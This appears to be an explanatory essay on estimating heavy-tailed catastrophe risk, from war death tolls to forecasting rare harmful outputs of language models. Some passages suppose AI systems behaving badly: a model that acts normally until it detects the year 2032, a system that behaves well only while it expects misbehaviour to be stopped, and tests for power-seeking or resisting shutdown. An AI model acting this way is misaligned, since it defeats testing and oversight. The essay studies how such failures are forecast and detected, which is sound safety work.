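The simplest method, a hard cap, keeps the power law and treats any event with a death toll above the world population as one that kills everyone. Truncation removes events beyond the limit and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. An exponential cut-off multiplies the density by exp(−x/c), which sets no strict maximum but makes events far above c practically impossible.

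Cirillo and Taleb use the transformation that they later applied to epidemics. If L is the smallest size of interest and H is the largest possible size, they replace each size y with

φ(y) = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

This transformation barely changes sizes far below H, but it increases those near H without limit. When L is tiny, a death toll of 10 percent of H becomes 10.5 percent, 50 percent becomes 69 percent, and 99 percent becomes 461 percent. Because the transformed sizes have no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them and then convert the result back to the original scale.

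The table applies each method to Clauset's fit, with a held at 0.53 and a limit of 8 billion. Each chance is for a single war above the threshold. Battle deaths exclude civilians, so the figures illustrate the methods and are not forecasts.

| How the curve ends | Chance of matching the Second World War | Chance of 1 billion deaths | Mean deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | 1.6% | 0.19% | 10.5 million |
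| Transformation | 1.6% | 0.18% | 9.3 million |
| Truncation | 1.6% | 0.12% | 5.6 million |
| Exponential cut-off, c = 1 billion | 1.3% | 0.02% | 1.9 million |

We can't tell from the record which row is right, because the rows predict nearly the same number of wars as large as the Second World War. Among 51 wars, the expected number is about 0.8 in the first three rows and about 0.7 in the last. Yet the highest mean is more than five times the lowest.

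In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb applied their transformation to 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They scaled the casualty counts to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion and estimated ξ at 1.59 (standard error 0.13), which gives *a* = 0.63. For conflicts above 145,000 casualties, they report a shadow mean of 36.9 million, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. Their shadow mean may be somewhat high, since their formula and published parameters give about 30 million.

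Cirillo and Taleb found that raising H, the upper limit on deaths in a war, from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the mean by less than 10 percent, and they conclude that the exact limit is unimportant. This is true for small changes in H, because the mean grows only as H to the power 1 − a, where a is the tail exponent. But if some practical obstacle kept any war from killing more than a tenth of the world population, the mean would fall by more than half.

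### Whether the peace since 1945 is a real change

These estimates assume that wars still start and grow as they used to. The relative calm since 1945, often called the long peace, could mean they don't. Clauset counts a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

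To test whether chance could produce such a calm, Clauset kept the starting years of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the record. In 62 percent of these simulated histories, some period of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars. He then extended the simulations beyond 2003 and found that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years before 95 percent of simulated histories had more large wars than the real one. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he put the figure at 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, that point would come only a few decades sooner.

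The 62 percent includes calm periods that start at any date. If an analyst has a reason to expect a change around 1940, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons soon afterwards, the evidence of a change is stronger. At the 1823–1939 rate, about ten large wars should have begun in the next 64 years, and the probability of five or fewer is about 6 percent. But that rate includes an unusually violent period, with ten large wars between 1914 and 1939.

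Clauset accepts that any test on so few wars is weak. He rules out only a dramatic change, and suggests that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset a real decline in Europe.

His model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Nearly all of this estimate comes from a single observation, the Second World War itself, which is one of 95 wars in the data. About 52 wars begin per century at the historical rate, and if each has a 1 in 95 chance of being that large, the chance of at least one is 42 percent.

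Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the frequency of large conflicts since 1500. In their data, conflicts with more than 5 million casualties began 93 years apart on average, so a few decades without one are weak evidence of change. *No peace in our time?* objects that this average ignores population growth. After scaling for population, it estimates a gap of about 37 years between conflicts with 10 million casualties, and it argues that none has occurred since the 1940s or early 1950s. At that rate, the probability of 70 years without one would be about 15 percent. The version of the paper with 565 conflicts gives a gap of 52 years and a probability of 26 percent. The objection is sound, but it weakens the case against the long peace without refuting it.

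Taleb had already called the long peace a statistical illusion in an essay about Steven Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that he was describing the past and had repeatedly denied in the book that major wars have become impossible. He uses "long peace" to mean the decline, almost to zero, of wars between great powers and between developed states.

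Pinker also gives reasons to think this was not luck. Conquest of territory has nearly vanished, conscription and military spending relative to GDP have fallen, and developed states no longer plan wars against one another. He adds that scholars noticed many of these changes more than three decades earlier, so they did not pick them out after an unusually long calm.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Clauset, Cirillo and Taleb pool conflicts from around the world, which could hide a real change among developed states. Pinker's evidence concerns how often those states fight, and is little help in estimating how severe a war between them would be. He agrees with Taleb that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage, and writes that the chance of war may have fallen while the worst possible war has become more destructive. A forecaster who accepts his argument should lower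 their estimate of how often developed states fight each other, but has no reason to assume a thinner tail.

### From large wars to extinction

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, argues that most of the expected harm from wars comes from the most extreme ones. He uses a published exponent of a = 0.41 for war deaths. With that exponent, wars in each tenfold range of size would, in the long run, kill about four times as many people as wars in the range below. For terrorist attacks, with a = 1.4, attacks in each range would kill 40 percent as many people as those in the range below.

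Hanson concludes that if the power law continues to very large sizes, a society willing to spend money on preventing small wars should spend far more on preventing enormous ones. He also notes that large wars often grow out of small ones, so preventing small wars may be the best way to prevent large ones. The two aims sometimes conflict, since nuclear weapons can discourage small wars while encouraging large ones.

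He then asks how often a war would end humanity, which he assumes needs at least 100 survivors living near one another. With a hard cap, the answer is about once in 1,000 years. His alternative is a soft cut-off:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

D is the number of deaths, T is the population, and S is the size that the power law assigns to the disaster. A disaster with S equal to T kills half the population, and one with S equal to nine times T kills 90 percent. The formula represents a world in which some people are much harder to kill than others, because they are remote, well supplied or protected.

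Under the soft cut-off, the chance of a war that leaves fewer than 100 people alive is about 1 in 500,000 a year. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, with Hanson's exponent and starting rate, would make it about 1 in 3,000. The three methods barely differ for a war that kills 3 percent of humanity, so the 500-fold difference between the hard cap and the soft cut-off comes entirely from assumptions about who survives. Hanson therefore recommends refuges if resistance varies widely between people. If it doesn't, he thinks refuges would help little, because almost no disaster would leave humanity close to the borderline between survival and extinction.

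### Catastrophes of all kinds

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to estimate base rates, or how often events of a given kind have happened. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 a year.

He finds that, for events that kill more than 1 percent of people, frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of people who die. This is a power law with a = 1, and it implies a rate of 0.002 a year for events that kill at least 10 percent, or about a 5 percent chance in 25 years.

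Smaller events are less common than this rule predicts. If 1/r held down to 0.1 percent, events of at least that size would occur 0.2 times a year, but Steinhardt finds 0.08. The tail exponent between 0.1 and 1 percent is therefore about 0.6. Extending this flatter part of the curve to the whole population gives an extinction rate of about 1 in 800 a year, while extending the steeper part above 1 percent gives 1 in 5,000. Steinhardt publishes neither figure, and neither is adjusted for the chance that some people would survive.

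The combined record also mixes different processes. All 17 fast events above 1 percent in his full list were wars, famines or epidemics, and the rates of these three types have not changed together. His larger list, which starts at 0.1 percent, has nine famines in the first half of the 20th century and one in the second, a drop he attributes to better food production and storage. If that improvement lasts, the old combined rate is too high for famines, but not necessarily for wars or epidemics. Records also become more complete over time, which makes early catastrophes look rarer than they were.

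### How the choice of data changes the extinction estimate

Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* reaches a much lower estimate from a longer record of war, Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, which covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. Grilo calculated the share of the world population that died in conflicts in each of the 601 years, then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. The exponents in the table are approximate and follow from his published probabilities.

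| Years included | Lowest share killed in a year | Approximate a | Extinction risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 48% | 0.034% | 1.0 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Worst 22% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst 32 years (5%) | about 0.6% | 4.4 | 1 in 110 billion |

Estimates from the same data thus differ by a factor of more than 10 million. Grilo prefers the lowest because the most extreme years should be the most informative about even more extreme ones. Extreme value theory uses high thresholds for the same reason. He considers 32 points enough for a reliable fit and attributes the steep drop above 0.1 percent to the fact that deaths cannot exceed the world population.

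That explanation is doubtful, because the worst year in the data killed just under 1 percent of humanity. The hard cap has no effect at that size, and the transformation and the soft cut-off change it by 1 percent or less. If the drop is real, something else must limit wars. Public pressure to end a war may grow as more people are drawn into it, or very large alliances and fronts may become unmanageable. Neither would necessarily limit a war fought with nuclear or biological weapons.

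The drop may also come from grouping the data by year. The worst years were in the first half of the 17th century, and Grilo links them to the Thirty Years' War. That war spanned 31 calendar years, so most of the 32 points in the steepest fit could come from a single conflict. Splitting a war into years also prevents its full toll from appearing as one large event.

Those years rank so high only because Grilo corrected for missing records. Without the correction, the worst years were those of the two world wars. Brecke suggested that the catalogue captures 3 to 5 percent of deaths in 1400 and perhaps 10 to 25 percent by the 1700s, but called this little better than a wild guess. Grilo's version of the correction multiplies the deaths of the Thirty Years' War by 11 or 12.

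Grilo also fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst 10 percent of years. The median estimate of yearly extinction risk was zero, the mean was 0.6 percent, and the 95th percentile was 5 percent. He rightly rejects the highest estimates, because at a yearly risk of 5 percent humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. The same check can't distinguish between the three rows in the table, because even a yearly risk of 1 in 8,000 gives a 93 percent chance of surviving those 600 years.

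### Events larger than the tail predicts

A fitted tail can also be too thin. Didier Sornette, who co-wrote the early study of data breaches, calls an event a "dragon king" if an additional mechanism that operates at extreme sizes makes it far larger than the rest of the distribution would suggest. For example, a small leak in a dam may erode the structure until it collapses, which can release far more water than the leak did. An AI catastrophe might be a dragon king if its cause did not also produce small incidents.

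One test for dragon kings uses the gaps between the largest events, where a gap is the logarithm of the ratio between one event and the next largest. Under a power law, the gap between the largest and second-largest events follows the same distribution as the gap between a new record and the old one, and averages 1/a. The second gap averages half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. The analyst multiplies the second gap by 2, the third by 3, and so on, which gives all the gaps the same expected size. A dragon king makes the first gap much larger than the other adjusted gaps. If several events might be dragon kings, the analyst has to test their gaps together, because two dragon kings of similar size leave only a small gap between them.

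None of the largest events in these three records is clearly a dragon king. In the ten-event record used earlier, the largest event has size 40 and the next has size 9. The adjusted gap between them is about 1.4 times the average of the other adjusted gaps, and chance would produce a ratio at least that high 27 percent of the time. For terrorism, with a = 1.4, the probability of a gap as large as the one between the 2001 attack on New York and the next deadliest attack is about 9 percent. In Cirillo and Taleb's unscaled data, the Second World War's 73 million deaths are less than twice the 38 million of China's Three Kingdoms wars, and ratios of that size are common with a = 0.67.

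The test has little power when the tail is very fat. With a = 0.53, the largest war would have to be about 285 times the size of the second largest to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the Second World War were the second largest, the largest would need 4.7 billion battle deaths, more than half of humanity. The record of wars therefore can't rule out dragon kings, because the test would miss any smaller than that.

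Grilo acknowledges that dragon kings are possible but replies that the unobserved tail could just as easily be steeper than the fitted one. Even if the two errors are equally likely, the possibility of a flatter tail accounts for most of the average risk, as it does whenever the exponent is uncertain. Giving 99 percent weight to Grilo's lowest estimate and 1 percent to his fit to the worst 48 percent of years produces a combined risk of about 1 in 800,000 a year, more than 100,000 times his preferred figure.

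## Forecasting a model's worst failures from a smaller test

An evaluator can fit a curve to a language model's results on a small test, then check the forecast by sending the same model many more queries. Checking a curve for the sizes of wars requires waiting for more wars.

Developers need to forecast a model's worst failures because a safety test typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may process billions a day. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a model that is likely to comply with a dangerous request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

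### Giving every query a score

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. This probability varies from query to query, and its highest values show how close the model came to failing, even if every answer in the test was harmless.

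They convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn through the scores can never predict a probability above 1. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test, estimate the share of queries that would exceed each one, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share:

ln P(score exceeds s) = d − c × s

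To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that one query in n should exceed, which is (ln n + d)/c.

Suppose the line from a test of 1,000 queries implies that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The score then rises by 0.41 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| One query in | Score | Chance of a harmful answer |
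|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 45% |

A model that looks safe in the test would thus often give harmful answers to a few of the queries in a large deployment. The forecast is sensitive to the slope, which is estimated from only ten points. The one-in-a-million query has a forecast 6.5 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, but that chance would be 15 percent if the score rose 30 percent faster beyond the test, and 2 percent if it rose 30 percent slower.

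Jones and colleagues describe this pattern as a power law because −ln p falls as a power of n. But the method assumes that the scores themselves are thin-tailed, with a survival function that falls exponentially (ξ = 0, the Gumbel case of extreme value theory). This assumption needs testing because it rests partly on an analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training.

### How accurate the forecasts were

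For the main test, a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues calculated how likely each of four Claude models was to give one particular harmful answer to each query. They used the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The straight-line forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumes that −ln p is lognormal and fits all the scores rather than the top ten, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases and the lognormal forecasts in 72 percent. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

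The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

Larger tests reduced the error of the straight-line forecast much more than that of the lognormal forecast. The table shows the published errors, in orders of magnitude, averaged over all deployment sizes.

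| Queries in the test | Straight line | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

We would expect this pattern if the far tail behaves differently from the rest of the distribution. The top ten of 100 queries are the top 10 percent, which may not be extreme enough to show how the far tail behaves, while the top ten of 1,000 are the top 1 percent.

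Many queries that each carry little risk can also be dangerous together. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the lognormal forecast.

The probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute to calculate, but it doesn't include harmful answers worded differently. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for forecasts that used the highest probability in the test. In cases where a deployment query reached a 50 percent chance of a harmful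 answer but no test query had, the method predicted this 75 percent of the time.

The straight line didn't always forecast better than the lognormal. Jones and colleagues also gave a model thousands of instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions, where some answers involved seeking power or resisting shutdown. On single questions, the straight line's average error in the probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the lognormal. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the straight line's error was 0.07 and the lognormal's was 0.06.

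These experiments support extrapolation over a limited range. In forecasts of the worst query, the deployment was at most 900 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think reaching billions of queries would take "only slightly more extrapolation", but going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers about twice as many orders of magnitude as their longest forecast. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. Eight of the ten authors worked at Anthropic and all the models were Anthropic's, so tests by outsiders are especially useful.

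*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a later test, uses a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk, then predicts the chance that the riskiest unseen query exceeds a given risk level. It reports reliable predictions, but the test was easy. It used 30 percent of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70 percent, so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The queries were 309 originals with 25 paraphrases each, and if the split was random, nearly every original had versions in both sets.

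### Three reasons a forecast can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum found that one source of the method's errors is noise in the ten scores. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest of 1,000 scores is a one-in-1,780 value, but the method treats it as a one-in-1,001 value. The other nine scores have smaller errors of the same kind. Together, these errors make scores appear to rise too quickly with the number of queries, so the forecast tends to be too high. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated the risk about twice as often as they underestimated it. A different formula for assigning probabilities to the scores can remove the average bias, but not the random error.

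Curvature is another source of error. Straight-line forecasts are too high if the survival function of the scores falls faster than an exponential, and too low if it falls more slowly. An evaluator could estimate ξ instead of assuming it is zero, but *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns against trusting such estimates too readily. With only ten scores, the estimate would be even more uncertain than the insurer's with 50 losses.

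The most serious errors arise when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. The fitted line then describes only the common inputs, and the forecast can be far too low. Fitting a different curve won't fix this if scores on common inputs contain little information about the rare kind. This is an example of the general problem of mixtures.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts, using messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They scored each message by the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

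In one case they show, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test. They chose this case to show a large error, and its underestimate was the ninth largest among 40 sets of prompts. The finding for all eleven models is stronger evidence. The errors in that finding were also in the opposite direction from those Jones and colleagues usually found, perhaps because real messages are more varied than queries that one model writes from a single set of instructions.

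### Training the model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line fits it better. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, for example if its ordinary scores rose to match its worst ones. In one run that used the same split throughout and had no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a score.

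They tested it in two artificial settings. In the password game, a small language model is told to keep a password secret while users try to extract it. About 0.3 percent of the prompts are attacks that a computer optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none, but a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. In the other, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15 percent of the grids contain many traps. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords and grids.

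| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for an accurate forecast | 60 | 14 |
| Training only to reduce risk or improve performance | below 6 | 15 |
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | below 6 | 6 |

These are squared errors, so reductions of 14 and 60 times made the typical error about 4 and 8 times smaller. In the grid, ordinary training for better performance improved the forecast as much as the new method did. The new method did better there only after Schwarzer and Niekum also applied a correction to the forecasts, which raised its reduction factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

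In the password game, training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, but ordinary safety training lowered it about as much. At such low probabilities, an accurate forecast of the remaining risk has little practical value.

The method can also reduce the error by squeezing all the high scores together, without making the tail straighter. In a harder version of the password game, it cut the squared error by a factor of 185. When Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the scores to roughly their expected spread before training, the error was five times larger than the original error. They think squeezing is a valid way to improve a forecast but changes the model a lot, and they treat the rescaled figure only as a diagnostic.

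A gentler version of the training limits both changes. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic messages, and most of that gain remained after rescaling. On the toxic messages, the typical error fell by a factor of about 1.8, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. This is better evidence than the 60-fold result that a model's tail can become more predictable, although the effect is modest.

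Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and scored language models only on the first token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. A model could therefore lower its score by leaking the password later in the reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the version they had trained leaked it in none. But the training requires scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs, so a developer would still have to run a large test at least once. Its main use would be making later forecasts from small tests more reliable.

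### Looking for failures directly

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by making the event more common in the test. The evaluator draws inputs from a distribution that favours failures, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If the test makes an input a million times as common as it is in normal use, a failure on that input counts as a millionth of a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight types of text. They picked tokens with frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and limited each estimation method to 65,536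 runs of the model.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The next best method split the model's activations (its internal values) into two parts and assumed the parts were independent. It could then combine every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both methods beat ordinary random sampling.

This ranking partly reflects how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often finds no failures and returns an estimate of zero, and their measure of error doesn't work with zeros. They adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison with a measure that accepts zeros. They found that the best method depends on how much worse it is to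 underestimate than to overestimate. Their own method, which searches among activations instead of texts, did best or tied for best when the two errors were about equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, Wu and Hilton's activation method did better because it tends to overestimate.

Wu and Hilton use importance sampling to estimate how often a particular output occurs across all inputs, while Jones and colleagues use the straight-line forecast mainly to predict how likely a harmful answer is on the worst input. Importance sampling requires a way to find inputs that cause failures and to calculate how common those inputs are in normal use. The straight-line forecast needs neither, but it relies on the tail continuing as before.

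Schwarzer and Niekum add that causing severe failures on purpose could be dangerous even during a test. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation, so this is a practical concern for agents with tools, though less so for a model that only produces text in a closed system. For text, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method for sampling rare, unwanted responses that improves on direct sampling by a factor of 100 million.

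### Estimating risk from the inside

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes one approach. It starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, works out approximately how each layer of the model transforms that description, and uses the result to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output.

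Wu and Hilton explain why estimating the probability of a failure might work even when searching for one doesn't. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible. But anyone who understands the function can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simpler example, in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of all three is 10^-18, too small to measure in practice by random sampling. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. An estimate based on the model's internals avoids assuming a straight tail, but it requires a correct account of how the model's parts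 depend on one another.

ARC acknowledged in 2024 that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. ARC then refocused on a more specific goal, outperforming random sampling, according to *ARC progress update* (2025). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for a simple type of neural network with random weights. Parulekar and Liu note that the paper's guarantees and experiments don't cover trained language models.

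*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example of what such methods might eventually catch, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The model's scores on ordinary queries might show no sign of the change, so a line fitted to the highest scores would miss it. Importance sampling would find the failure only if its search reached inputs that the model treated as coming from 2032.

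## Checking whether large events share a cause with small ones

Extrapolating from small events to large ones assumes that one stationary process produces both. If the worst AI incidents have a different cause from the everyday ones, the incident record can mislead in the same way as tests run before 2032 on a model that changes its behaviour that year. This could happen if a rare process exists alongside the common one, or if systems cross a threshold of capability beyond which failures are far worse. A single failure could also affect thousands of users at once because they rely on the same model, or a system could behave well only while it expects misbehaviour to be stopped.

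### What a record without catastrophes rules out

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 harmful events comes from a rare process that does enormous damage. A record of 200 events has an 82 percent chance (0.999^200) of containing none of these. In that case, an analyst would fit the tail to 200 ordinary events and see no sign that anything was missing. Someone who had thought it 50 percent likely that this rare process exists would still think it 45 percent likely after seeing the record.

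An empty record does limit how common the rare process can be. If it causes a fraction p of all events, the chance that n independent events include none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 200 events the limit is 1.5 percent, or 1 in 67. The roughly 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database would lower it to about 1 in 530, but only if someone had established the cause of each incident. Lowering it below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 events.

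This limit applies only to how often the rare process produces events, not to how large they are. If ordinary events average 1 unit of harm and events from the rare process average 10,000, the overall average rises from 1 to 11 when 1 event in 1,000 comes from the rare process. At the highest rate compatible with 200 events that were all ordinary, the average would be about 150. Fitting the tail more carefully can't narrow that range, because the fit uses only ordinary events.

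### A mixture whose weights come from judgement

An analyst can add the missing process to the model by hand. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, does this for a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over the picking of goods. Data on the robot's failures don't exist yet, so he starts from a "lookalike", the distribution for older mechanical systems. He then adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

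F(t) = (1 − ε) × F_ordinary(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Each F gives the probability that a value is at most t. F_extreme is a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the generalised Pareto, with a positive shape parameter ξ. Perrier suggests that experts choose ε and ξ based on their sense of how prone AI is to rare failures, then revise both as data arrive.

Those two choices almost entirely determine the far tail. In the table, ordinary losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and extreme losses follow a generalised Pareto distribution with scale 10. All parameter values are invented.

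| ε | ξ | Chance that 200 events include no extreme failure | Chance that an event exceeds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 82% | 1 in 11 million |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 82% | 1 in 240,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 13% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 13% | 1 in 24,000 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 400, and a record of 200 events with no extreme failures would not exclude any row. Revising the estimates would also be slow. If ε is 0.001, the first extreme failure comes after 1,000 events on average. Collecting 50 extreme failures would take about 50,000 events and would still give only a rough estimate of ξ.

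Perrier also suggests assuming that the AI system fails like the system it replaced, refitting the curve as data come in, and switching to a heavier tail if the curve fails a test of fit. The usual tests would miss a rare extreme process, because one with ε = 0.001 moves the cumulative curve by at most 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone typically produces gaps of several points in a sample of 200.

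The mixture is still useful because the analyst must state how likely an unseen process is and how bad it could be. Others can then dispute those two numbers, which fitting a single curve would implicitly set to zero.

### Damage that begins at a threshold

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), a short theoretical paper, describes a model in which a fat tail arises from a threshold. A number α describes the system and fluctuates at random. While α is below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. When α rises above that value, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a different state, with a loss that depends on how far it jumps.

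The shape of the tail depends on how the loss varies with the excess, the amount by which α passes the threshold. Perrier allows two possibilities, with very different results.

In one, the loss is enormous just past the threshold and smaller further on, as in

loss = 1 / excess^k

The loss is then larger than y only if the excess is smaller than y^(−1/k). If α is about equally likely to fall anywhere near the threshold, the probability of such a loss is proportional to y^(−1/k). The loss therefore has a power-law tail with exponent a = 1/k, even if α is thin-tailed. With k = 1, a loss above 1,000 is a tenth as likely as a loss above 100, because α must land in a band a tenth as wide.

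In the other, the loss grows with the excess:

loss = excess^k

A large loss now requires a large excess, so the tail of the loss depends on the tail of α. Suppose α is normal, the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, and the loss equals the excess in standard deviations. The loss then has a thin tail, since a loss above 2 is about 43 times rarer than a loss above 1, and a loss above 4 is about 32,000 times rarer than a loss above 2. The loss has a power-law tail here only if α has one, and its tail exponent is then the tail exponent of α divided by k.

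Perrier's theorem doesn't distinguish these cases. It equates the chance of a loss above y with the chance that α passes the threshold by at least some margin, and assumes that this margin shrinks to zero as y grows. Under this assumption, arbitrarily large losses would be as likely as crossing the threshold at all, so losses would not follow a power law. The proof then uses a margin that grows with y, and reaches a generalised Pareto tail by assuming that α also has a suitable tail. The margin also grows with y in Perrier's worked example, a standard form from catastrophe theory, because the distance to the new state is proportional to the square root of the amount by which α passes the threshold.

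The mathematics therefore shows that a threshold produces a fat tail if the loss grows without limit close to the threshold, or if the fluctuating quantity is already fat-tailed. The first condition is hard to believe for AI. Perrier suggests that α might measure computing power, how agent-like a system is, or the strength of attacks on it. In each case, a system barely past the threshold would have to do more damage than one far past it. The paper has no data, and Perrier calls the meaning of α an open question.

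The threshold is a more plausible worry than the fat tail, especially if α drifts upwards. Suppose the threshold is four standard deviations above the mean of α, the mean rises by one standard deviation a year, and 1,000 events occur each year.

| Year | Chance that an event crosses the threshold | Expected crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.13% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 4 | 16% | 159 |

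There is a 97 percent chance that the first year has no crossings, in which case the 3/n rule would put the rate below 0.3 percent. That limit is correct for the first year, but the process changes, and by the third year the true rate is more than seven times the limit.

### Many firms relying on one model

Failures can spread through a shared supplier even if there is no threshold and no AI misbehaves. The most obvious suppliers are the three companies behind over 80 percent of deployments in the report by Trout and colleagues.

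In a hypothetical group of 10,000 firms, each firm has a 0.9 percent chance a year of a failure of its own that costs $100,000. Three providers each serve 2,700 of these firms. Each provider has a 0.1 percent chance a year of a defect that costs every one of its customers $100,000.

An ordinary year has about 90 failures and $9 million in losses, and the total rarely passes $12 million. A year with a provider defect adds $270 million. There is a 97 percent chance that ten years of records will include no such year. A single firm wouldn't notice much difference either, because the shared defect raises its yearly risk only from 0.9 to 1.0 percent.

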